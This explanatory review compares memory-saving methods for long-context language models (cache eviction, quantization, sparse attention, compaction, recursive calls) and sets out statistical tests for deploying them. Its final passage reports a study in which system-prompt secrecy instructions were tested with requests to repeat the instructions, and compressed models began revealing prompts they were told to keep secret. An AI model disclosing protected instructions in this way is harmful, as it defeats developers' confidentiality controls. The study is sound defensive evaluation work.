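When Park and Hwang tested RULER texts of 4K tokens with the wrong description, one written for questions about novels, the score fell only from 62.2 to 58.7. This suggests that the method is fairly robust and that the exact wording of the description contributes only part of its advantage.

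Another test measured the time and memory saved by reusing a compressed cache, with an 8K-token text and 200 questions. TaskPress took 48 seconds. Processing the text again and compressing it for each question took 115 seconds. Keeping the full cache and compressing a copy for each question took 50 seconds but used five times as much memory as TaskPress.

### Averages that depend on one task

TaskPress's higher average than the full cache on LongBench depends on one task, a question-classification test called TREC. With half of the tokens deleted, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.4 over 14 tasks, compared with 44.9 for the uncompressed model. Its TREC score rose from 29.5 to 63.5. Without TREC, the compressed model averages 45.1 and the full-cache model 46.1.

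The TREC baseline is also suspiciously low. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) reports 73.0 for the same model on the same task with a full cache. Differences in the prompt or scoring could explain a gap that large. Eviction may have compensated for a bad prompt, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how much information eviction preserves.

Wesch and colleagues studied much smaller budgets, down to 2% of the cache. Their method, KV², picks a small set of distinctive tokens and then has the model process only those again, which takes less time and memory than having it repeat the whole text, as KVzip does. They hid the question during compression but left the task instructions visible.

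The gains at the smallest budgets are large. On 16K-token RULER texts with 2% of the cache kept, Qwen3-8B scored 81.5 at finding several needles at once and 90.6 at finding several values for one key. With KVzip, it scored 0 on both.

KV²'s advantage over KVzip mostly disappears at 10%. On LongBench, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6 with KV² and 41.3 with KVzip, but the gap comes from one task, finding a hidden passkey, where the scores were 99.0 and 61.0. Both methods average about 40 on the other 15 tasks. KVzip did better on all three single-document question sets and on two of the three summary tasks. Wesch and colleagues call the overall margin inconclusive and say their method helps most when the evidence is sparse.

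How much of the text KV² should reprocess also depends on the cache budget. For Llama on RULER texts of 4K tokens, the best share was 10% for a 2% cache, 50% for a 5% cache and 100% for a 10% cache. The researchers suggest that a larger cache has room for evidence spread across the text, which the method can find only by reprocessing more of the text.

### Counting scores near the floor, and forgiving summary scores

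Wesch and colleagues report that their gains are also concentrated in synthetic counting, which would be surprising for a method that works best with sparse evidence. The task, from LongBench, is to count the different passages in a text. Llama scored 8.9 with a full cache and 10.9 with KV² and a 2% cache, while the other methods scored between 2.5 and 10.5. The full-cache score is so low that the task can't show whether a smaller cache hurts counting.

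The summary tasks in LongBench are a more useful test of cache compression than the passkey task because a summary needs most of the document. With a 5% cache, KV² lowered Llama's passkey score by 1.5 points, from 99.5. Llama's scores on the three summary tasks fell by 16% on average, and by 22% on government reports.

Summary scores can also drop only slightly when a summary leaves out most of the document. They measure how much wording a summary shares with a reference, and almost any fluent text on the right subject shares some. In tests by Tian and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 16.0 on summaries with its full cache. It still scored 11.8, about three quarters as much, when StreamingLLM cut the cache by a factor of 128.

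### Longer texts and newer models

KVzip did well at moderate budgets in the studies above but much worse in *Verify Before You Fetch* (Kumar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Its tests used 18 tasks at 32K and 128K tokens. Some came from RULER, including the common-words task, and the rest were question-answering tasks from the LOFT benchmark. The table shows how much of its full-cache performance each model kept with KVzip, averaged over the tasks.

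| Model | 12.5% of the cache | 6.25% | 3.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.9% | 19.2% | 8.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 54.1% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.0% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

In tests by Wesch and colleagues, KVzip with 10% of the cache kept 84% of the full-cache LongBench average on Llama-3.1-8B and 88% on Qwen3-8B. The comparison shows that a good LongBench average doesn't guarantee good results on other long texts, even with a slightly larger cache budget. The models, tasks and lengths all differ, so it's unclear which of them caused the gap.

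Qwen3.5-9B may have done worst because of its architecture. Qwen3.5 models use full attention in only a quarter of their layers, so their caches may hold less duplicated information to throw away. If so, eviction could become riskier as more developers build memory savings into their models.

Kumar and colleagues also report that sampling tokens at random, with a higher chance for those an eviction method scores highly, worked better than keeping only the top scorers. This fits the worst-case theory, in which fixed rules have no guaranteed advantage over sampling. Their full method, VerKV, kept 80–95% of full-cache performance with 3.13% of the cache on the GPU. However, it also fetches entries from a complete copy in ordinary memory, so this result doesn't show how well a model performs when those entries are lost.

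The published average covers 18 tasks and doesn't separate aggregation from retrieval. Common words is one of several RULER tasks among the 18, so the method could do badly on it without changing the average much.

### Quantization needs its own tests

Unlike eviction, which can drop a line from a list, quantization keeps every line, but the lost precision could still cause the model to misread one.

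*Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) compares two quantization methods, KIVI and TurboQuant, with SnapKV and CaM. The paper reports output quality, speed and the compression each method actually achieved with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on six LongBench datasets.

The 4-bit version of KIVI gave the most stable quality across the two models. SnapKV generated text fastest on long inputs. CaM improved some question-answering scores considerably, but both its quality and its actual compression varied with the workload. The paper concludes that compression ratio alone is a poor guide to how a method will perform.

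TurboQuant randomly rotates each stored vector before rounding it. The rotation spreads unusually large numbers over all the channels, so one simple rounding rule works for every vector. It also stores one extra bit per number to correct the rounding error, so that the scores between queries and keys are right on average.

Quantization may do relatively well on tasks that ask for totals rather than single facts, because rounding errors can average out. If rounding changes each token's attention weight by about 10%, up or down at random, a head that reads one token gets the full error, while a head that averages 1,000 equally weighted tokens has an error of about 10%/√1,000, or 0.3%. This expectation has to be tested, because the calculation covers only one step in one head, and a model that counts spam messages still has to judge each message correctly.

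The available comparison is encouraging but narrow. When Park and Hwang rounded a full cache to 4 bits, the LongBench average fell from 44.9 to 44.4 on Llama-3.1-8B and rose from 44.8 to 45.2 on Qwen3-8B. On Llama, the three summary scores fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points each. The score on government reports fell by 0.3 points from rounding alone, and by a further 3.1 points when SnapKV also deleted half of the tokens.

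The eviction runs all used the 4-bit cache as well, so deleting half the tokens left an eighth of the original bytes, and deleting 75% left a sixteenth. The results therefore don't show that quantization beats eviction at equal size. A fair test would compare a 4-bit cache with a 16-bit cache that keeps about a quarter of the tokens.

Four bits is also a mild setting. Qiu and colleagues found 2-bit quantization very destructive on Qwen3-8B, so a result at 4 bits doesn't carry over to fewer bits.

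### The tasks that are missing

Most models in these studies have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table lists each study's tasks that need more information as the text grows.

| Study | Model sizes | Text lengths | Tasks that need more of a longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4–8 billion | Mostly up to about 4K tokens | None in the main benchmark |
| Tian and colleagues | 3–14 billion | LongBench documents and RULER texts | One RULER aggregation task, summaries |
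| Park and Hwang | 8 billion, with some tests at 32 billion | 16K for RULER, plus LongBench | Common and frequent words, summaries, passage counting |
| Wesch and colleagues | 7–8 billion | 4K and 16K for RULER, plus LongBench | Common and frequent words, summaries, passage counting |
| Kumar and colleagues | 4–9 billion | 32K and 128K | Common words, reported only in an average |
| Agrawal and Mayer | 7–8 billion | LongBench documents | Summaries |

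None of the six studies used OOLONG. Passage counting is the only task in the table that requires an exact total, and the models fail it even with a full cache. The common words task is the most informative of the rest, but a system can find the ten repeated words after losing much of the list. A method could pass every task in the table and still be unable to count the invoices a supplier sent.

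Running the missing test would take little new software. Park and Hwang built their experiments on kvpress, as did Wesch and colleagues, and kvpress includes several of the methods they compared. An evaluator could keep that code and replace the RULER texts with OOLONG lists of 8K to 64K tokens. The test would need stronger models than Llama-3-8B, which scores close to guessing on those lists.

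## What published tests of sparse attention, mixed attention and summaries show

To test a memory saving built into a model's design, the developer has to train a full-attention version of the same model for comparison. MiniMax, a Chinese company, has compared designs in this way since 2025. It adopted a mix of linear and full attention, went back to full attention, and then adopted sparse attention.

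### A mixed model that matched full attention on the usual tests

MiniMax-Text-01, released by MiniMax in 2025, has 456 billion parameters and interleaves full-attention layers with layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention whose memory doesn't grow with the input. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025), Haohai Sun, who led pretraining for the M2 model family that replaced it, describes how the company tested the design.

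During development, the mixed design scored as well as full attention on MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems) and LongBench, the only one of the four with long inputs. At a larger scale, the model had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where it has to follow a chain of facts to reach an answer. Sun gives no scores for these deficits, so their size is unknown.

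The team then developed proxy tests for this weakness that took less computing power, and adjusted the design until the mixed model seemed to match full attention again. Sun wasn't convinced, because nobody had checked whether the proxies would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses. The harder the task, the more computing power it takes to measure a difference reliably, which is a problem for a project meant to save computing power.

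MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 with full attention in all 62 layers, partly for quality and partly because linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, which had caused serious problems while MiniMax was training an earlier reasoning model. Server software also had less support for reusing stored text with alternatives to full attention.

### A sliding window that tied at 32K and lost at 128K

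MiniMax also tried mixing full attention with sliding-window attention, so that some layers read only recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports what happened when MiniMax continued pretraining a model at M2's scale with several versions of the mix, for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The last two rows of the table give results for translation to and from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using reference material in the prompt.

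| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window mix |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER common words, 32K | 99 | 99 |
| RULER several needles at once, 32K | 99 | 99 |
| RULER common words, 128K | 90 | 72 |
| RULER several needles at once, 128K | 99 | 93 |
| Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

On RULER, mixed attention made no difference to scores up to 32K tokens, but at 128K it lowered them by 18 points on common words and 6 points on needles. A test that stopped at 32K would have missed these losses, and a test with only needles would have shown a third of the loss on common words.

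The results were less clear after the researchers fine-tuned both versions to follow instructions and act as agents. The sliding-window mix scored lower than the other version on five of seven agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs (50.2 against 54.7), and a simulated telecom help desk (21.0 against 32.5). It scored higher on the other two, including a retail help desk (67.5 against 62.3). Its average over all seven was only about two points lower, at 43.7 against 45.8.

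Some of these differences are probably noise. On GAIA-103, the scores of 53.4 and 51.5 correspond to 55 and 53 correct answers out of 103. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, also considers the results more nuanced than a simple win for full attention. MiniMax itself concludes only that the mix did significantly worse on tasks longer than 32K tokens. It found small differences in both directions on shorter tasks.

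The experiment is also weak evidence about models that use sliding windows from the start of training. According to Sun, heads that look up earlier text form early in pretraining, and continued training can hardly change them. Such a model might form those heads in its full-attention layers, so Sun recommends studying the long-context performance of models such as Gemma.

### Why MiniMax adopted sparse attention anyway

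MiniMax-M3, released in June 2026, uses MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) in 57 of its 60 layers, according to Tan and colleagues. In its announcement, MiniMax says it did this for "context scaling" in agents, whose contexts get longer with every tool call. The computation required for full attention grows with the square of the context length. At a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token, and MiniMax reports that it processes prompts more than 9 times as fast and generates text more than 15 times as fast.

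This explains why MiniMax wanted a design that uses less compute. Sun had predicted in 2025 that the benefits would grow as contexts got longer. In the announcement, MiniMax doesn't explain how it resolved its earlier doubts about evaluation. It reports only that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in its experiments.

A sliding-window layer attends only to recent text, whatever the question is, while an MSA layer keeps the whole cache and selects what to read by content. The MSA layer divides the cache into blocks of 128 tokens and scores each block by its best-matching token. Each group of heads then reads 16 blocks, always including the current one, for a total of at most 2,048 tokens.

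*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, whose authors include Sun, tests this on a model with 109 billion parameters. The researchers trained one version with MSA almost from the beginning. They converted another after 2.6 trillion tokens of full-attention training and gave it 400 billion more tokens with the new design. A full-attention model with the same total budget of 3 trillion tokens served as the baseline. They then gave the converted model about 140 billion tokens of long-context training and tested it at 128K:

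| Test at 128K tokens | Full attention | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| RULER: all tasks | 72.00 | 72.12 |
| RULER: several keys, queries or values | 96.63 | 98.87 |
| RULER: variable tracking | 97.80 | 96.80 |
| RULER: questions about passages | 47.80 | 46.80 |
| RULER: common and frequent words | 46.35 | 45.00 |
| HELMET: all tasks | 46.53 | 45.93 |
| HELMET: many-shot learning | 70.40 | 72.80 |
| HELMET: re-ranking and answers from retrieved passages | 34.60 | 32.50 |

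MSA did much better than the sliding-window mix. Its needle scores rose slightly and its word scores fell slightly, but the paper gives no error bars, so it is unclear whether either change is real.

The word scores are hard to interpret because the paper averages the common-words task with the frequent-words task, which needs only a sample of the text. If the full-attention model scored 90 on frequent words, it scored only about 3 on common words, and MSA could hardly have lowered that. The baseline in the M2 experiment scored 90 on common words at the same length, so a stronger baseline is possible. Separate scores for the two tasks would show whether the baseline was this weak. The HELMET re-ranking row has a similar problem because it combines a linear task with a constant one.

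The paper also doesn't repeat the agent benchmarks on which the sliding window had done worse. Instead, it reports perplexity on agent transcripts, which measures how well a model predicts each next token. On all four sets, the sparse and full-attention models scored between 1.15 and 1.28 and differed by at most 0.007. Most tokens in a transcript are easy to predict from the text just before them, so missing one important fact from 100,000 tokens earlier might barely change a model's average.

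The results for the finished M3 don't fill this gap. MiniMax says MSA helped the model through a 24-hour programming task with 1,959 tool calls, but gives no result for a full-attention version. M3's score on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, comes from agent software that discards the entire history once it passes 64K tokens, so it doesn't measure performance with a million-token context. The MSA paper lists closing the "residual long-context retrieval gap" as future work.

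### Word counting in other designs

*Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a model that learns which cache entries to store. At 32K tokens, the model averaged 99.4 on RULER's eight needle tasks with and without pruning, but its common-words score fell from 82.7 to 68.4 with pruning. The average over all 13 tasks fell by only 0.4 points because variable tracking and question answering improved. The table lists these results next to MiniMax's, but the needle and word columns cover slightly different RULER tasks in each row.

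| Design | Length | Needles: full attention | Needles: reduced | Words: full attention | Words: reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window mix at M2 scale | 128K | 99 | 93 | 90 | 72 |
| MSA | 128K | 96.6 | 98.9 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| Self-pruned cache | 32K | 99.4 | 99.4 | 82.7 | 68.4 |

In all three designs, the word score fell more than the needle score. The designs differ so much that one selection rule is unlikely to explain this, although three comparisons are limited evidence.

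Results also vary with the model, so testing a design on one model can miss losses on another. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) adds a fixed-size working memory to existing models and retrieves older text from outside it. On Llama-3.1-8B at 128K tokens, its average RULER score was about a point higher than full attention's. On Mistral-7B at 32K, it was about eight points lower, with the largest losses in finding a needle among similar ones and in the two word-extraction tasks.

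*FreeSolo* (2026) tests sparse attention in models of about 340 and 800 million parameters. The design improves long-context retrieval, but variable tracking and word aggregation "remain difficult".

In *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), one design's average RULER score fell from 94.7 at 32K tokens to 60.5 at a million. At a million tokens, letting the design read more raised the score, from 52.7 for a version that read about 6,000 tokens to 65.0 for one that read about 19,000. These scores are averages over all 13 tasks, so they can't show whether the extra tokens helped with counting or only with retrieval.

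### Sparse attention can beat full attention

The best evidence on the other side comes from Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*. Their design, HiLS, divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and adds a special token to the end of each chunk that learns to summarise the chunk's keys. At each step, the model scores these summaries and attends to the 32 highest-scoring chunks, along with a window of about 512 recent tokens.

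Most chunk-based designs use the scores only to choose chunks. In HiLS, the scores also determine how much weight each chunk gets in the output, so ordinary next-token training can teach the model to choose better chunks.

Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of attention in small models of 345 million parameters, trained on texts of 8K tokens. The sparse designs all used 2,048 selected tokens plus the recent window. In the variable-tracking task, a model has to follow a chain of assignments such as "X2 = X1" to find which variables share a value.

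| Design | Single needle, 8K | Variable tracking, 8K | Single needle, 512K | Variable tracking, 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Full attention, changed position encoding | 100 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliding window only | 18 | 22 | 0 | 8 |
| NSA (an earlier DeepSeek design) | 49 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| HiLS | 100 | 72 | 99 | 66 |

HiLS scored twice as high as full attention on variable tracking and kept working at 64 times the training length. In single-needle tests at 4 million tokens, it found 96% of the needles.

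Much of HiLS's advantage at long lengths comes from how it encodes positions. With the standard encoding, it also scored zero on every task at 16K. Full attention still failed at 512K after its encoding was changed, though, so sparse selection seems to matter too. In a fairer comparison, both kinds of model were trained further on 256K-token texts. At that length, HiLS found 100% of single needles and full attention found 99%, but on variable tracking HiLS scored 56 and full attention scored 5.

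Hu and colleagues suggest that full attention gives a little weight to every irrelevant token, and that this noise adds up over a long text. This matches Yang and Li's planted-token calculation, in which reading fewer tokens helped retrieval but hurt averaging.

None of these experiments tests averaging. The RULER tasks for the small models were needle retrieval and variable tracking, in which the amount of evidence stays constant as the text grows. The researchers had also turned 5% of the training samples into needle tasks, so every model had been trained on retrieval. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on LongBench, where HiLS averaged 33.2 and a full-attention model with an extended context averaged 31.7.

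Model size also affects the results. Full attention scored only 34 on variable tracking at 345 million parameters, while MiniMax's 109-billion-parameter baseline scored 97.8 at 128K, one point above MSA. Hu and colleagues argue for testing small models on RULER, because a larger model may make up for inaccurate selection in other ways. But MiniMax's mixed design seemed fine in small models, and its weakness appeared only in a large one. An evaluator would therefore want to compare selection rules on small models and also test the model that will run in the product.

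### What comparisons of DeepSeek's designs cover

DeepSeek's current models use DSA, a later design than NSA that selects individual tokens instead of chunks, so NSA's score of 49 on a single needle doesn't apply to them. A selector that scores a chunk by the average of its keys can miss a chunk with one important token and 63 irrelevant ones.

DeepSeek trains DSA in two stages, according to Tan and colleagues. The selector first learns to imitate the model's full attention, and then the whole model trains with sparse attention. Alibaba's Qwen Sparse Attention follows the same two stages but selects small blocks. MSA also has a warm-up with full attention.

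This kind of training fits retrieval better than aggregation. After the warm-up, MSA trains the selector by comparing its scores with the model's attention only over the blocks the selector has already chosen, so the selector gets no direct signal that a block it left out mattered. If a head needs to average over a whole list, a selector that imitates the model's top 16 blocks well can still leave out most of the list.

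Hu and colleagues' comparison of sparse designs lists whether each one finds needles perfectly, how far it works beyond its training length and how developers train it. They give DSA a "yes" for needles but left it out of their own experiments, arguing that a selector trained to imitate full attention can't do better than full attention. Their comparison has no column for counting, and none of the tests in this section combine a total with a lookup, the kind of task behind Ding's lower bound on sparse attention.

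### Summaries help most when the answer is in a few places

Compaction saves memory without changing the model, so an evaluator can test it with any model, including closed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that compacts its context whenever the context fills up. To limit cost, the smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 used them to answer. The table also includes their recursive system, which the next part explains.

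| Method | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Input kept outside the context, code only | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, with one level of model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, with three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Compaction raised scores by 34 points on code questions and by 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus. Many of the inputs for these two constant tasks are too long for GPT-5 to read, so even a rough summary is better than no input. Compaction barely changed the scores on the linear and quadratic tasks. The two-point gain on OOLONG equals one question out of 50.

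Zhang and colleagues' OOLONG results may not show whether summaries can preserve the information needed for counting. Both sets of lists fit within GPT-5's input limit, so the agent may rarely have summarised them. The cost per question was similar with compaction ($0.13) and without it ($0.14), which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also argue in general terms that summaries can't preserve this information, because compaction assumes that some early details can safely be forgotten.

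The results for Qwen3-Coder differ a little. Compaction raised its OOLONG score from 36.0 to 44.1 and its cost from $0.06 to $0.15, so the agent probably did more work. The eight-point gain is still close to the sampling error for 50 questions.

A proper test would force the agent to summarise, for example after every 16K tokens of a 128K list, and use a strong model to write the summaries. It should also vary when the agent gets the question, because an agent that already knows the question can keep a running total in its summaries, while one that doesn't has to keep every label.

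### Keeping the input outside the context

The recursive system of Zhang and colleagues stores the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it all into the model's context. It gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the text. The code can also call another model on any piece, in a loop if necessary, and save the answers in variables. The model sees only a short beginning of each long printout, so that printouts don't fill its context. In the GPT-5 version, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces. On an OOLONG list, this saves context but doesn't reduce the reading, because some model still has to label every line.

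The two middle rows of the table show the effect of adding model calls. With code alone, GPT-5 scored 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, because keyword searches can find most of the documents it needs. It scored 36.0 on OOLONG, less than when it read the list directly, because a keyword search can't determine whether a question asks about a person or a place. Adding one level of model calls raised the OOLONG score to 56.0.

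Part of the improvement on OOLONG-Pairs comes from code writing out thousands of pairs that the model would otherwise have to generate one by one. The gain from 0.1 to 43.9 with code alone is therefore weak evidence that the system remembers more.

Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast when they ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.1. Putting the input in a file instead of the prompt raised its score from 0 to 84.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, but only from 40.2 to 48.0 on OOLONG.

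More levels of calls don't always help. GPT-5 improved on both OOLONG tasks as the allowed depth increased from one level to three, but Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two, and was 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues traced this to syntax errors in the code it wrote, which each extra level can multiply. One level of calls on OOLONG cost $0.43 per question on average, three times as much as reading the input directly, and the cost varied widely, with a standard deviation of $0.85.

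### A reproduction on much shorter lists

*Think, But Don't Overthink*, the reproduction in which recursive calls lowered Kimi K2's OOLONG score from 86.6 to 60.0, also reports that they lowered scores on a needle retrieval task. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both found every needle when they read the text directly. With one level of calls, Kimi K2 found 90% and DeepSeek found 85%. With two levels, DeepSeek found 70%. DeepSeek's average time per needle question rose from 3.6 seconds with direct reading to 89.3 with one level of calls and 344.5 with two.

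The logs show some of the causes. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek once answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, from 2 to 126. Kimi K2 sometimes computed a count correctly in its code, then returned the line of code that would print the number instead of the number itself.

This study gives useful evidence about cost and reliability but little about long lists. It used the first 20 OOLONG questions with inputs between 1K and 65K tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used inputs of 131K. The label counts in its examples are 3, 4 and 5, which suggests lists of a few dozen lines. If the dataset stores the questions about each list together, all 20 could be about the same list. Zhang and colleagues found that their system consistently beat GPT-5 only on inputs longer than 16K tokens, so a loss on short lists doesn't contradict their results.

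The study ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so the drop from 86.6 to 60.0 equals about five questions. The study also describes a harsher scoring rule for counts than the OOLONG paper does, giving 0.25 instead of 0.75 for an answer that is off by one, although according to its notes the scoring matches OOLONG's official code. If the harsher rule applied, small counting errors would account for more of the drop.

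### Compressing text into vectors

Another way to shorten the input is to train a second model to compress it before the main model reads it. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder together with a 4-billion-parameter main model on nearly 400 billion tokens for each compression level. The encoder reads the text in windows of 1,024 tokens and averages its internal representations of every 4, 8 or 16 neighbouring tokens into one vector. The main model reads these vectors as if they were tokens, while the instructions stay as ordinary text.

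The compression happens before prefill, so it also lowers peak memory. At 512K tokens, the version with 16-fold compression peaked at 23 GB, while nearly all the cache-compression methods in the comparison ran out of memory on a 141 GB chip. The compression also does not depend on the query.

Giving the full text to a smaller model is a fair alternative to compression. At 64K tokens, the version with 16-fold compression took 0.21 seconds to produce its first token and scored 66.25% on LongHealth, a set of questions about clinical documents. An uncompressed model with 0.6 billion parameters took 0.97 seconds and scored 32.75%.

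Averaging 16 tokens into one vector can blur the exact number a question asks for, so Li and colleagues let the model reopen any 1,024-token segment as ordinary text. This greatly improved its scores on RULER's eight needle tasks at lengths of 4K, 8K and 16K. However, the model could open 16 segments of a 4K or 8K text and 32 of a 16K text, enough to reopen the whole input at every length. To count items in a 128K list, it might have to open all 128 segments, which would undo the compression.

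An OOLONG question has about 39 tokens, so 16-fold compression would leave two or three vectors and 4-fold compression about ten. That may be enough to tell a question about a person from one about a place. The needle tests don't show whether it is, because they require the vectors to preserve one exact number, while OOLONG requires them to preserve the topic of each of 3,200 lines.

Li and colleagues also compressed the model's own reasoning on MATH problems. Once the model had written 768 tokens, the system replaced the oldest 512 with 32 vectors, and it repeated this after every 512 more tokens. The average cache was about a third as long, and accuracy fell from 92.46% to 90.52%. That is 97 more wrong answers on 5,000 problems, an increase of about a quarter, although Li and colleagues call the result nearly lossless.

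The system keeps the latest reasoning steps as ordinary text, and MATH solutions usually build on those steps. A reasoning model that labels a list line by line and then adds up the labels needs the earliest ones as much as the latest, but most of them would be stored in vectors by then.

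## Decide whether a memory-saving method is safe to deploy

A company choosing a memory-saving method only needs to know whether the method can do its users' tasks about as well as a full cache, at the lengths they use. Each requirement below comes with a reason and a result that should stop the deployment.

### State the claim so that it can fail

A claim like "no quality loss at 4× compression" is hard to test unless it specifies the model, the method and its settings, the memory budget in bytes, the input lengths, the scaling classes, and whether questions come before or after compression.

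A claim that a memory-saving method is safe has to name the model, because results often don't transfer to other models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of compacting an agent's context. One of them, which deletes the agent's earlier reasoning before writing the summary, lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, but didn't lower Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when compaction began at 160K tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260K or later. The two models with context windows of a million tokens scored about the same at every compaction threshold.

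Each of these scores comes from only three papers with two runs each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the scores are a good reason to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. A claim fails this requirement if its evidence was gathered with a different model, a larger budget or an easier type of question than the product will have.

### Test at the longest length the product will serve

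Some losses appear only at long lengths. MiniMax's sliding-window mix matched full attention at 32K tokens but fell 18 points behind on the common-words task at 128K. If the product accepts 128K-token documents, a test at 32K is not enough.

The shortest inputs matter too if the budget is a percentage, since 10% of a 500-token prompt is only 50 tokens. A fixed budget in bytes instead gets tighter as the input grows.

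The method fails if its loss is too large at any length the product accepts. The company can then lower the length limit. If the full-cache baseline does badly at the longest length, the product shouldn't offer that length for the task, whichever cache it uses.

### Choose the largest acceptable loss in advance

In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable loss relative to the baseline, and approves the memory-saving method only if the data rule out a larger loss. A score that is "not significantly different" from the baseline's is not enough for approval, because a small test can fail to detect a bad method's loss.

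The margin should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does. For a service that answers 10,000 questions a month, a margin of 2 percentage points means accepting up to 200 more wrong answers a month. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to pick one that the method passes.

In the invented retrieval test with 400 questions, 8 regressions and 4 gains, the drop is 1 point with a standard error of 0.86. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 1 + 1.645 × 0.86 = 2.4 points, so the method fails a 2-point margin. It fails even though the drop is not significantly different from zero, so a nonsignificant drop is not enough to show that a method is safe to deploy.

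The number of questions needed depends on *p*, the share of answers that change between right and wrong in either direction, and on the margin *m*. If the two versions are really equally accurate,

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p}{m^2} \approx \frac{6.18\,p}{m^2}$$

The 1.645 keeps the chance of approving a method at or below 5% when its true loss equals the margin. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of approving a method with no loss.

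| Answers that change | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 120 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 25% | 15,500 | 3,900 | 620 |

The last row is realistic, since 22.5% of Kaplan's hard problems changed result between two runs even without compression. Setting the randomness to zero can reduce these changes, but then the test no longer matches a product that uses randomness.

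The formula can underestimate how many questions are needed. If the method really loses 1 point and 5% of answers change, passing a 2-point margin takes about 3,100 questions instead of 770. The number also rises when questions share a list, nearly sixfold in the invented example with 25 questions per list.

Each scaling class needs its own margin and its own result, because an average across classes can hide a loss in one of them. A method fails if the upper limit of its loss exceeds the margin for any class the claim covers.

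### Report regressions as well as averages

A method that breaks 100 answers and repairs 100 others leaves average accuracy unchanged. But the users who got the broken answers are worse off, and they may all have been doing the same kind of task.

In *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B. They collected questions on which the model scored at least average with the full cache and lost more than 10% of that score with compression. The table shows the share of the full-cache score that each method lost on those questions. GEAR is a quantization method that also stores a correction for part of the rounding error.

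| Task | Full-cache score | Lost with KIVI | Lost with GEAR | Lost with H2O | Lost with StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 31.6 | 22% | 25% | 22% | 23% |
| Question answering | 52.0 | 45% | 45% | 35% | 42% |
| Code | 97.0 | 69% | 69% | 41% | 37% |

Gao and colleagues chose these questions because the methods caused losses on them, so the figures show how severe a loss can be for the people affected, but not how common such losses are. KIVI and GEAR had only minor average losses on the whole benchmark, but lost more than two-thirds of the score on the worst-hit code questions.

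Detecting rare failures takes large samples. If a method fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 requests. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

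An evaluator should list the regressions by question type and read some of them. The method fails if regressions cluster in a question type that the product needs, even if the average score passes.

### Check that the model still follows its instructions

Most products begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Users rarely ask about these instructions, so ordinary accuracy tests can fail to show that a memory-saving method has dropped one.

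Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Each system prompt told the model not to reveal its instructions and gave it a task with a checkable rule. They compressed only the system prompt, then asked the model either to do the task or to repeat its instructions.

When the instruction to keep the prompt secret came first, the models kept following the task rule even under heavy compression, but they began to reveal the prompt. When it came last, task performance fell quickly instead. StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O tend to keep more of the later text, so the order of two instructions can determine which one the model still follows.

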